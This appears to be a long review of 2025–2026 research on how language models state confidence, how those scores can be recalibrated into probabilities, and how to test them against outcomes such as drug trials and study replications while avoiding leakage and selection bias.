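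In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions on general knowledge, maths and common misconceptions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings covered 78% to 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

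A preference for round numbers seems to be one cause. On the normal scale, 94% of GPT-5.2's ratings were multiples of five. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 0 to 73, 77% were still multiples of five. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the models kept giving ratings near 100, and their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well. Telling GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster made almost no difference.

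A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for every model. By a rough conversion of the published results, AUROC rose by about 0.02 at most.

Models' confidence ratings can cluster as much in words as in numbers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested seven small models, six of which reported at least 95% confidence on more than 87% of usable trials. Replacing the numbers with ten categories didn't fix this and disrupted the models' answers. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used GPT-4o-mini to check 21,041 trial reports against a reporting checklist. The model rated its confidence "high" for about 91% of its 886,788 decisions, "medium" for the rest and "low" for none.

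Those two confidence labels were still informative, since high-confidence decisions had a macro-F1 of 0.95 against the correct labels and medium-confidence decisions had only 0.31. A reviewer could therefore have checked only the "medium" decisions, but could not have used the confidence labels to pick out the worst 2%.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, show that users have few cutoffs to choose from when a model uses only a few confidence values. Qwen3-32B used only eight values when it classified film reviews as positive or negative, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. With the least confident 23.6% of its answers set aside, the rest were 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to raise the cutoff to the next available value and set aside 39.7% of the answers.

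Their remedy is again a probability-weighted average, this time digit by digit. Suppose a model writes "95", but the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, while the second was certain to be 5. The adjusted confidence is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5, or 92. With this method, a user could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of answers. But calibration hardly changed, with the average ECE across four datasets going from 0.235 to 0.234.

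A model whose scores bunch together can still have other information about its answer, as the linear probe results showed. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B just after it had answered a question. When they replaced the activations from a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. These activations also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

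### A rubric that one model ignored

*Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline* (Haupt, Weiß and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on finding wrist fractures in 2,298 X-ray images from 1,000 children, half of whom had a fracture. For each image, the models answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 90 for 99.4% of the images, despite a rubric for the confidence score.

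| Model | Accuracy per patient | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.9% | 56.1 | 65.4 | 0.493 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.5% | 79.0 | 79.2 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.6% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.518 |

The models were close to guessing, so their confidence scores could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. A well-calibrated model that was equally unsure would have given about 50 for nearly every image. Those scores would also be bunched together, but they would accurately reflect the model's uncertainty.

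GPT-4o may have used the scale differently from the researchers. It mostly gave high numbers with "yes" and low numbers with "no", as if the number were the chance of a fracture. Haupt and colleagues applied the 1 − c conversion to "no" answers, so if "no, 10%" gave the chance of a fracture, they turned a 10% chance into 90%. GPT-4o was right half the time, so reading its scores correctly probably wouldn't have made them useful, but the same mix-up could ruin a good score.

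The study did not test a prompt without the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric affected the other two models. All three models are now old, and reading X-rays differs from weighing written evidence. The study is mainly a reason to plot the scores before calculating anything else.

### Newer models on ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The prompt explained that 100 means certain, 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among the four options. A volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

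The last column below is the Brier score each would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence. An actual score below this means the confidence ratings carried useful information about individual answers.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
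| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models did about as well as the volunteer. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of the scale and was right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly gave ratings near 25 or between 80 and 100, and its confidence, read as a probability, was worse than having no estimate. Models can therefore avoid bunching their ratings, but a recent model isn't necessarily well calibrated.

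ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, the Brier score of 0.1875 for someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. Five models did worse than this. But random guessers get a good Brier score just because they know they are usually wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 falls short of that baseline even though its confidence ratings were informative.

The questions also make it fairly easy to spread out the ratings. A quarter of them are unknowable, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid on a given day, so 25 is an obvious rating for these. Another quarter are calculations that most of the models got right. Evidence on drugs is rarely so clearly either certain or unknowable.

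### Stated confidence, repeated answers and token probabilities

Stated confidence is the easiest to collect, but there are two common alternatives. One is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree. The other is to use token probabilities, where the provider reveals them. Three studies from 2026 compare some or all of these methods:

- Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven models decide whether students' science answers met a rubric item.
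- Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had eight models rate texts for qualities such as politeness. A rating counted as correct if it was within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points out of 100.
- Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, gave four models 94 multiple-choice cases with images, 20 times each.

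The table gives the ECE for each method.

| Task | Stated confidence | Repeated answers | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading, average of seven models | 0.166 | 0.229 | 0.235 |
| Social science, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.417 | 0.426 | 0.186 |
| Ultrasound, GPT-5 | 0.176 | 0.206 | – |
| Ultrasound, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.208 | 0.168 | – |

No method was best throughout. Measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agreed did poorly in grading because the models nearly always gave the same answer, even when it was wrong. All five answers matched in 89.5% of cases and the average agreement was 0.97, but accuracy was only about 74%. The difference of 0.23 accounts for almost all of the ECE.

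The good result for token probabilities in social science may also have a simple explanation. The method measures how likely the model was to write the exact rating it gave, and this probability tends to be low when many numbers are plausible. Judging by the published errors, the models' ratings were usually too far from the human ones to count as correct. A method that gives low confidence will look well calibrated on such a task, even if its confidence is no higher for correct ratings than for incorrect ones.

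If scores will be recalibrated, a method's discrimination matters more than its ECE, because recalibration can correct the level of the scores but can't improve a poor ranking. Stated confidence and token probabilities discriminated about equally well for the larger grading models, with average AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.64. Repeated answers reached only 0.55.

The ultrasound results were different. For Gemini 3 Pro, the confidence stated with the first answer had an AUROC of 0.532, while the share of 20 answers that agreed had an AUROC of 0.790. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, stated confidence did slightly better, at 0.706 against 0.668. There were only 94 cases, so most of these figures are uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

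Han and colleagues also tried multiplying the two measures. If a model chooses an answer in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80%, the combined score is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. The combined score had the highest AUROC for every model except Claude, and the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE for all four. Some of the improvement in ECE is automatic, because the models were overconfident and multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a smaller number. The researchers also devised the combined score on the same 94 cases, so it needs a test on new ones.

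GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it twenty times. Han and colleagues suggest that about ten answers per case are enough.

Filtering data by an unreliable confidence score can also do harm. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate sentences from US Federal Reserve minutes, then estimated how the Fed's stance on interest rates moved with inflation. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's ratings. Keeping only ratings with a confidence above 90 lowered it further, to 0.026. A team that drops low-confidence claims before its analysis could distort its results in the same way.

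### More reasoning on a grading task

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning improves stated confidence, running GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning on each of their three datasets. Their task, applying a rubric to a written answer, is closer to scoring evidence than the trivia and maths questions in most studies of reasoning. The figures are again ECE.

| Reasoning | Long chemistry answers | Short science answers | Short electronics answers |
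|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.101 | 0.085 | 0.119 |
| Medium | 0.093 | 0.081 | 0.125 |
| High | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.116 |

The differences are too small to matter. The test had no condition without reasoning, so it shows only that additional reasoning made no difference. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, which suggests that more reasoning helps some models a little, up to a point.

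Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also compared two versions of Qwen3-80B, one of which reasons at length. The reasoning version was better calibrated on the long chemistry answers (an ECE of 0.142 against 0.197) but worse on both sets of short answers. The reasons given when scoring a body of evidence resemble a long answer more than a short one, so reasoning at length may improve calibration there too, but a comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence for this.

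### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration by bands groups past claims by score and replaces each score with the share of its group that proved true. The method is easy to explain, but each band needs enough outcomes, and two nearly equal scores on either side of a boundary can get very different probabilities.

A logistic fit, also known as Platt scaling, puts a smooth S-shaped curve through the outcomes:

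p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

Here s is the raw score, p is the probability, and a and b are fitted to the data. Because only two numbers have to be estimated, this method needs fewer outcomes, but the true relationship may not follow this kind of curve.

A monotone fit, or isotonic regression, finds the probabilities that best match the outcomes while never giving a higher score a lower probability. If claims scored 0.7 proved true less often than claims scored 0.5, it merges the two groups and gives them the same probability.

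Suppose a scorer has rated 200 claims and the outcomes are known. The last two columns show the fitted probabilities.

| Raw score | Claims | Proved true | Bands or monotone fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 120 | 72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In every group, the score was 30 percentage points higher than the share that proved true, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. The raw scores, used as probabilities, have a Brier score of 0.322, which is worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% every time.

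Mapping the three scores to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers the Brier score to 0.232. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.632.

The bands and the monotone fit give the same probabilities here because the share of true claims already rises with the score. If 10 of the 20 claims at 0.5 had proved true instead of 4, the monotone fit would merge them with the 60 claims at 0.7 and give both groups 34/80, or 0.425. The logistic fit has a of about −3.45 and b of about 4.30. It also gives probabilities for scores that haven't come up before, so a new claim at 0.8 would get about 0.50.

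### What a map can't fix

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected Brier score into three parts: randomness in the outcomes, relevant information that the score leaves out, and error in the mapping from scores to probabilities. Recalibration can remove only the mapping error. In the example, that error is 0.3², or 0.09, which equals the drop from 0.322 to 0.232.

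The remaining 0.232 is not much better than 0.25, because the raw scores didn't separate true claims from false ones very well. A map also can't separate claims that have the same raw score, so all 120 claims scored 0.9 get a probability of 0.6, even if the cancer drugs among them succeed 40% of the time and the other drugs 80%.

Separating such claims requires information beyond the score. Dey and colleagues tested this on yes/no reading questions, where a predictor that used both the score and the models' internal activations had a Brier score 0.012 to 0.017 lower than the best monotone map of the score alone. A team scoring evidence could add the ratings on individual criteria as inputs if it has enough outcomes to fit a weight for each.

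When Wang and colleagues recalibrated their social-science confidence scores, logistic fits cut GPT-5-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.533 to 0.031 but squeezed its scores towards the average accuracy. They call this squeezing "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score by the same number.

In the reported results, the logistic fit lowered GPT-5-mini's Brier score from 0.485 to 0.157, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 0.249, about the score for predicting 50% every time. In its usual form, temperature scaling can move a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below 0.5, so it can't correct a model that is 90% confident and right 20% of the time. If the scores carry little information, calibrated probabilities will all be close to the model's average accuracy.

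Better probabilities also don't guarantee better decisions, especially if a team keeps its old cut-off. In one of Dey and colleagues' tests, a system accepted answers with a score of at least 0.90 and sent the rest for review. Recalibration lowered Qwen's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero. In the example with 200 claims, a rule to pursue every drug above 0.8 would select 120 drugs before recalibration and none after.

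### Fresh cases and new fields

The recalibrated scores in the example have an ECE of zero only because the map was fitted to the same 200 outcomes used to calculate the ECE. On new claims from the same source, the Brier score would probably be about 0.238 instead of 0.232. The estimate for the lowest band is especially uncertain, since 4 true claims out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42% for the share of claims that are true.

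A fair test of the map therefore needs claims that weren't used to fit it. Abogunrin, Rey Sieiro and Lane, in *Calibrating Large Language Model Probabilities to Achieve Target Recall*, ran such a test on the step of a systematic review that selects studies by title and abstract. They fitted a monotone map to GPT-4o's probabilities on 20% of the records, chose a cut-off on another 20% and tested both on the remaining 60%. The system found 83% of the relevant studies, and 56% of the studies it selected were relevant. The abstract doesn't give the target for the 83% figure or any measure of calibration, so the study is more useful as an example of how to split the data than as evidence that the map worked.

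If the map is as good as it looks in the example, testing it on about 80 fresh claims would give an 80% chance of showing that it beats the raw scores. Showing that it beats a constant 50% would take about 360 claims, because that improvement is much smaller.

A map from scores to probabilities applies only to the model, rubric and field that produced its data. If a new version of the model gives every drug 9 more points, the old map will produce probabilities that are too high. Rewording the rubric can cause the same error.

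Calibration may also differ between medical fields. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. The average ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of that range is probably due to chance, since these are the best and worst results from 20 fairly small samples. ECE also varied by model, from 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o.

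Most teams have too few outcomes to fit a separate map for every specialty. A reasonable approach is to fit one map, check it separately in each large field, and refit it where the errors are clearly larger than chance would produce. A new model or rubric needs a new map by default, which the team can build quickly by rescoring old claims with known outcomes. The evidence given to the model must stop at the original date, because later evidence may include the outcome.

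### When there are too few outcomes

A team with only 30 or 40 known outcomes is safer correcting just the average score. If 40 claims have a mean score of 0.80 and 20 of them prove true, the team can lower every score by 0.30. This correction is still rough, because the 95% interval for the underlying share of true claims runs from about 35% to 65%.

If the team uses bands, it can pull the estimates for small bands towards the overall average. In the example, half of the 200 claims proved true. Adding ten imaginary claims to each band, five of them true, changes the estimate for the lowest band from 4/20 (0.20) to 9/30 (0.30). The estimate for the highest band barely changes, from 0.60 to 0.59. The number ten is a judgement, and the team should choose it before seeing the results.

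Another option is to use data from a field with more known outcomes. Dey and colleagues trained a separate predictor of correctness on labelled questions, applied it to unlabelled questions of a new kind, and fitted a monotone map to its predictions. In six tests, this lowered the mean squared error by 4.9% to 16.4% compared with reusing a map from the original questions. The method works only if the predictor's errors roughly average out at each score in the new field, and checking that still requires some known outcomes.

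Methods that use no known outcomes have done much worse. Wang and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on GPT-5-nano's ratings and stated confidence. The average ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248. A logistic fit to human-labelled examples reduced GPT-5-nano's ECE to 0.023 and its Brier score to 0.161.

Expert ratings are easier to collect than outcomes, but a score-to-probability mapping fitted to them predicts what experts would say, not how often the claims prove true.

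A team with only a few known outcomes should present the score as a ranking or a strength-of-evidence rating, without a percentage sign. If similar claims have a known success rate, the team can report that rate next to the score. Once it has enough outcomes, it can use them with its stored scores to fit a function that converts scores into probabilities.

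## Testing the scores against outcomes

A team needs outcomes both to turn scores into probabilities and to find out whether the scores rank claims well. The safest way to get them is slow: score claims whose outcomes nobody knows yet, then wait. A full test has six steps:

1. Write down the outcome that would show a score was right, with a threshold and a deadline. For zinc, this could be "a new randomised trial with at least 500 participants, published by the end of 2028, finds that zinc shortens colds by a day or more".
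2. Choose the claims by a fixed rule that also brings in claims the model is likely to score low.
3. Freeze the rubric, the prompt, the model version and the evidence, and store a dated copy.
4. Score every claim before anyone knows its outcome.
5. Run simple baselines on the same claims, such as the average success rate.
6. When the outcomes arrive, report ranking and calibration separately, each with a confidence interval.

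How well calibrated a scorer appears can depend on the definition of a successful replication. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate findings from 164 papers, using 13 definitions of success. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition. A scorer that gave every paper 50% would look well calibrated under some definitions and more than 20 points off under others.

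Trials have the same problem. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, looked up why 434 Phase 3 cancer trials had stopped early. The registry gave efficacy or futility as the reason for only 15.7% of them, and trouble recruiting patients for 28.1%. A team that counts every stopped trial as a failed drug would mostly be counting trials that stopped for other reasons.

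The outcome also has to match the wording of the score. If a drug works and its next trial has 80% statistical power, the trial has a 20% chance of missing the effect. The right score is then 100% for "this drug works" but 80% for "the next trial will succeed."

### From weak outcomes to strong ones

This table ranks the possible outcomes from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome | Main weakness |
|---|---|
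| Another model's opinion | The two models may have learned the same mistakes |
| Experts' opinion | Experts can share a mistake, and they often read the same reports |
| A surrogate measure, such as a laboratory marker | The surrogate can improve while patients do not |
| A trial starts, finishes or leads to approval | Money and interest affect this as well as the drug's merits |
| The pooled estimate stays the same as trials accumulate | The later estimate includes the earlier trials |
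| A new, independent trial or replication | A single study can be wrong, especially a small one |

The tests in the first two rows measure agreement, and the others come closer to checking whether claims are true. The surrogate used in DrugKLM's survival test was weak because the score and the test shared data. Several independent trials would be better than one, but few claims get them.

### Whether GRADE ratings predict stable results

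GRADE's levels have no percentages, but researchers have checked whether higher-rated results hold up longer. In *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues (2015) began with 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high. They cut each one back to its earliest trials, such as the first four or the first six, to make 160 partial bodies of evidence. Pairs of reviewers then graded these with a US version of GRADE, without seeing the final result. The researchers counted an early estimate as stable if the final one had a similar size and the same statistical significance.

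In an earlier survey, experts expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to stay stable, and at most 33% of those graded "insufficient", the lowest grade. By the strictest of three definitions of stability, 71% of high-graded estimates and 54% of insufficient ones stayed stable. The grades barely separated stable estimates from unstable ones, with a C index of 0.56 to 0.58 depending on the definition. The C index here is equivalent to AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

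The shortfall for high grades could be due to chance. Only 17 bodies of evidence got that grade, and 12 of them were stable, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 87%. The surprising stability of the lowest grade is harder to attribute to chance, but the design may explain some of it. The sample included only topics that ended with high-certainty evidence. This excluded topics where later trials only added confusion, which makes low grades look too strict.

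The design also favours the grades because the final estimate included the early trials, which made it bound to resemble the early estimate. If the early trials provide a share f of all the information, the sampling errors of the two estimates have a correlation of √f, or 0.71 when f is one half. High grades usually went to larger portions of the evidence, which overlapped more with the final estimate. Comparing each early estimate only with later trials would remove this overlap.

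The study gives a reason to test evidence scores against outcomes as well as reviewers' grades. A model that reproduced these reviewers' grades exactly would have had an AUROC below 0.6 for predicting which estimates would last.

### The SCORE programme

In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). Social Science Space (2019) reported that DARPA wanted software that would give social science findings explainable confidence scores at least as reliable as the best human methods. The programme sampled claims from 3,900 papers, collected human and machine forecasts, and had researchers repeat studies from 164 of the papers with new data. About half of those 164 papers replicated.

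People made the forecasts in two ways. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim and gave estimates, which the organisers combined. In Replication Markets, participants traded bets on the replication results. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports a median AUROC of 0.76 for both methods. The forecasts covered about 3,000 papers, but the researchers could check them against only 37 replications. If about half of those succeeded, the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.92.

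The choice of metric can also make such results look better. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, each by its best-performing metric. The median accuracies in the paper itself are 68% and 73%, respectively.

Three teams built automated systems that learned to predict the experts' assessments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but could not distinguish replicable claims from others. The human forecasts did contain useful information, so the systems seem to have learned the general level of the scores but not what made them informative.

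### A public competition on replication

The Center for Open Science followed SCORE with a competition that tested newer methods on claims whose outcomes the teams did not know. Teams could use language models, AI agents or any other automated method to score each claim from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. The table uses each team's best set of scores.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
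| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top fifth of scores minus bottom fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, no team beat 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 0.5. The competition's paper, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the median AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 after the teams received the first round's outcomes as training data. The best entries matched or beat earlier attempts on the same claims, depending on which claims are compared. This is progress, but the organisers want Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on automated scores.

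The third round shows why ranking and calibration should be reported separately. The scores still separated claims that replicated from those that didn't fairly well, but the most confident predictions were far too high. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had got used to the higher replication rates of earlier rounds. That can explain only a small part of the decline, because a team that answered 0.55 for every claim would have scored about 0.256, just above the baseline, and several teams did much worse.

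Choosing each team's best entry after seeing the outcomes makes these results look somewhat better than they would if one entry per team had been chosen in advance. The published summaries also don't separate language models from other methods, so the gains can't be credited to either.

### Good rankings with poor probabilities

The test most similar to scoring a body of evidence comes from biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. For example, a hypothesis might be that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. A real experiment had tested each hypothesis directly, and the researchers withheld its result from the models.

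Claude Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.752 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.737, so both ranked the hypotheses fairly well. But neither had a significantly better Brier score than a constant prediction of 0.5. Their probabilities were too low for a test in which half of the hypotheses were true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration a little but made the ranking worse.

Igoe and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with rewards for accurate probabilities. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177. Before this training, the model did better when it reasoned first, but afterwards the version that reasoned did slightly worse. When they trained a version on two of the three areas of biology and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its ranking ability didn't. A scorer validated on cancer drugs might therefore give well-calibrated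 probabilities for heart drugs but rank them badly.

Understanding mechanisms isn't enough for forecasting either. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances into questions. For advances after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79.2% of the time. When asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. A rubric that gives many points for a plausible mechanism could also predict outcomes poorly.

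### Baselines a score has to beat

A score can predict outcomes well without using the evidence. Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, asked six open models which proteins would become the target of a first trial for a given disease in the following year. With no evidence in the prompt, the models had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.77. Simply counting the related diseases each protein had already been tested for gave an AUROC of 0.754, so the models' results alone don't show biological insight.

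Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, used a stricter baseline: the same model with everything that identifies the treatment removed. The outcome was the difference between two arms of a trial, such as the share of patients who improved. Koyun defines interventional skill as

1 − (error with the treatment shown) / (error with the treatment hidden)

where error means the mean squared error. Claude Sonnet 5 removed 57% of the error of a constant prediction when it saw the treatment and 46% when it didn't. Its interventional skill was therefore 1 − 0.43/0.54, or 0.20, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.31. Most of its apparent success came from knowing the disease, the type of patient and the measurement. A conventional machine-learning model did worse when it saw the treatment, with a skill of −0.12.

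The figure of 0.20 is probably too low, because a model could still name the hidden drug's class 45% of the time from the rest of the description. A team scoring drug evidence can still copy the method easily by running its prompt once with the full evidence and once with only the disease, the type of patient and the trial's design. The difference in accuracy is roughly what the evidence adds.

A model also needs to be compared with a baseline that always predicts the average success rate, and the choice of average matters. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) uses two such baselines. For Phase 2 trials, predicting the industry average gave a Brier score of 0.408, while predicting the average of the paper's own dataset gave 0.218. A model could beat the industry average by a wide margin just by learning how often trials in the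 dataset succeed.

Very small tests make this worse. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 14 studies, nine of which had replicated. The best F1 score was 77%. If "replicable" was the positive label, answering "replicable" every time would have scored 78%.

### When the evidence contains the outcome

Outcome data can get into the evidence through fields that look harmless. In Fezzi's study, four models read the registry records of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials and predicted whether each trial would run to completion. The records included the number of patients, but when a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number with the number who had joined by then. The ratio of actual to planned patients alone had an AUROC of 0.755, while the planned number had no predictive value.

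A conventional model's performance fell from 0.716 to 0.556 without this field. The language models lost only 0.024 to 0.051, so they had other sources of information, though some of that information was memorized.

Siu and colleagues found a more direct leak. When models could see a current database of drugs, genes and diseases, their AUROCs rose to between 0.75 and 0.94. For most of the correct answers, the database already listed the trial the models were supposed to predict. With a version of the database from before the prediction date, the evidence added little or nothing.

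There are two ways to look for this error:

- Compare every field with its value on the date of the prediction. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps all earlier versions of its records, so this takes only a download.
- Remove one source of evidence at a time. If the score gets much worse without a source that should matter little, someone should check what that source contains.

A web search with a date limit can still reveal later events, so it is not a safe substitute for dated copies. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search result dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Search engines also rank old pages using what people cared about later.

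### Results the model already knows

Even with clean evidence, a model may reproduce the result from its training data. Fezzi gave the models a description of each trial without its title or registration number and asked for the number. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the correct eight-digit number for 69% of the trials, and the other three models did so for 43% to 63%. Such a number can't be guessed, so these trials must have been in the models' training data. Asking a model whether it recognises a trial is useless by comparison, because every model answered yes for at least 89% of them.

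The obvious remedy is to test only on outcomes from after the model's training data ended. Claude's AUROC was 0.899 on the main set of trials, with patient numbers withheld, but 0.722 on 136 trials that ended in December 2025 or later. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.844 to 0.647, and the other two models fell to 0.59 and 0.57, which may be no better than chance.

The later trials may also have been harder to predict, so memory doesn't necessarily explain the whole drop. Claude's training data run to June 2026 and GPT-5.5's to December 2025, so only Claude could have seen the results of trials that ended in between. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should be largest on those trials. It was only 0.010 there, compared with 0.237 on trials that ended too late for either model to have seen the results. But only nine trials in the latter group had stopped early, so the 0.237 figure is very uncertain.

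Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that simply comparing a model's performance before and after its training cutoff can't measure memory. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's training data ended. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions, though they couldn't have memorised the answers. Models know more about the world around the time of their cutoff than about later months, and this advantage fades as memory would.

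Their main remedy is to compare the model with a second one whose training data ended before all of the test questions. Suppose the first model's Brier score rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.22 after it, and the second model's rises from 0.20 to 0.24 over the same questions. The second model's increase of 0.04 can't come from memory. The other 0.03 of the first model's increase is the estimate of leakage, so without leakage its score before the cutoff would be about 0.18. This assumes that both models' scores would rise by the same amount if there were no leakage.

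A vague memory of the outcome is enough to distort a test. If a claim is true and the model would give it 60% without remembering the outcome, the squared error is 0.16. If a faint memory moves the score halfway to the truth, to 80%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

Stated cutoff dates are also approximate. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using the model's release date instead. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a method that checks a model's written reasoning for later information by splitting it into separate claims and working out when each became known. This can catch a model that cites a later result, but not one that uses the result without mentioning it.

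### Outcomes only for promising candidates

Companies rarely run large trials of drugs that look hopeless, so outcomes exist mainly for drugs that someone already thought were promising. This can make a useful score look worthless. Suppose a model gives 100 drugs a high score, and 40 of them would succeed in a trial. It gives another 100 a low score, and 10 of those would succeed. Companies test 50 of the high-scoring drugs, and 20 succeed. They test only five of the low-scoring drugs, picked because of encouraging unpublished results, and two succeed. Among the tested drugs, the success rate is 40% in both groups.

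Choosing which drugs to test weakens the correlation between scores and outcomes, even when the choice depends only on the score. If the tested drugs have half the spread of scores of the full set, a correlation of 0.30 across the full set shrinks to about 0.16 among the tested drugs.

SCORE chose its papers at random, but whether anyone attempted a replication depended on resources and on finding willing researchers. Psychology made up 24% of the sampled papers but 35% of the completed replications. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested using a market to select studies for replication in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. If researchers use a confidence score to select studies instead, the score determines which outcomes anyone will see.

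To detect the problem, a team can plot the scores of all claims and mark those with outcomes. If hardly any low-scoring claims have outcomes, the test provides little evidence about the lower half of the scale. The best remedy is to follow up a random sample, including low-scoring claims. If the team knows each claim's chance of follow-up, it can weight the results, so that a claim with a 1 in 20 chance counts 20 times. Weighting wouldn't work in the example above, because the reason for choosing the five drugs was unpublished.

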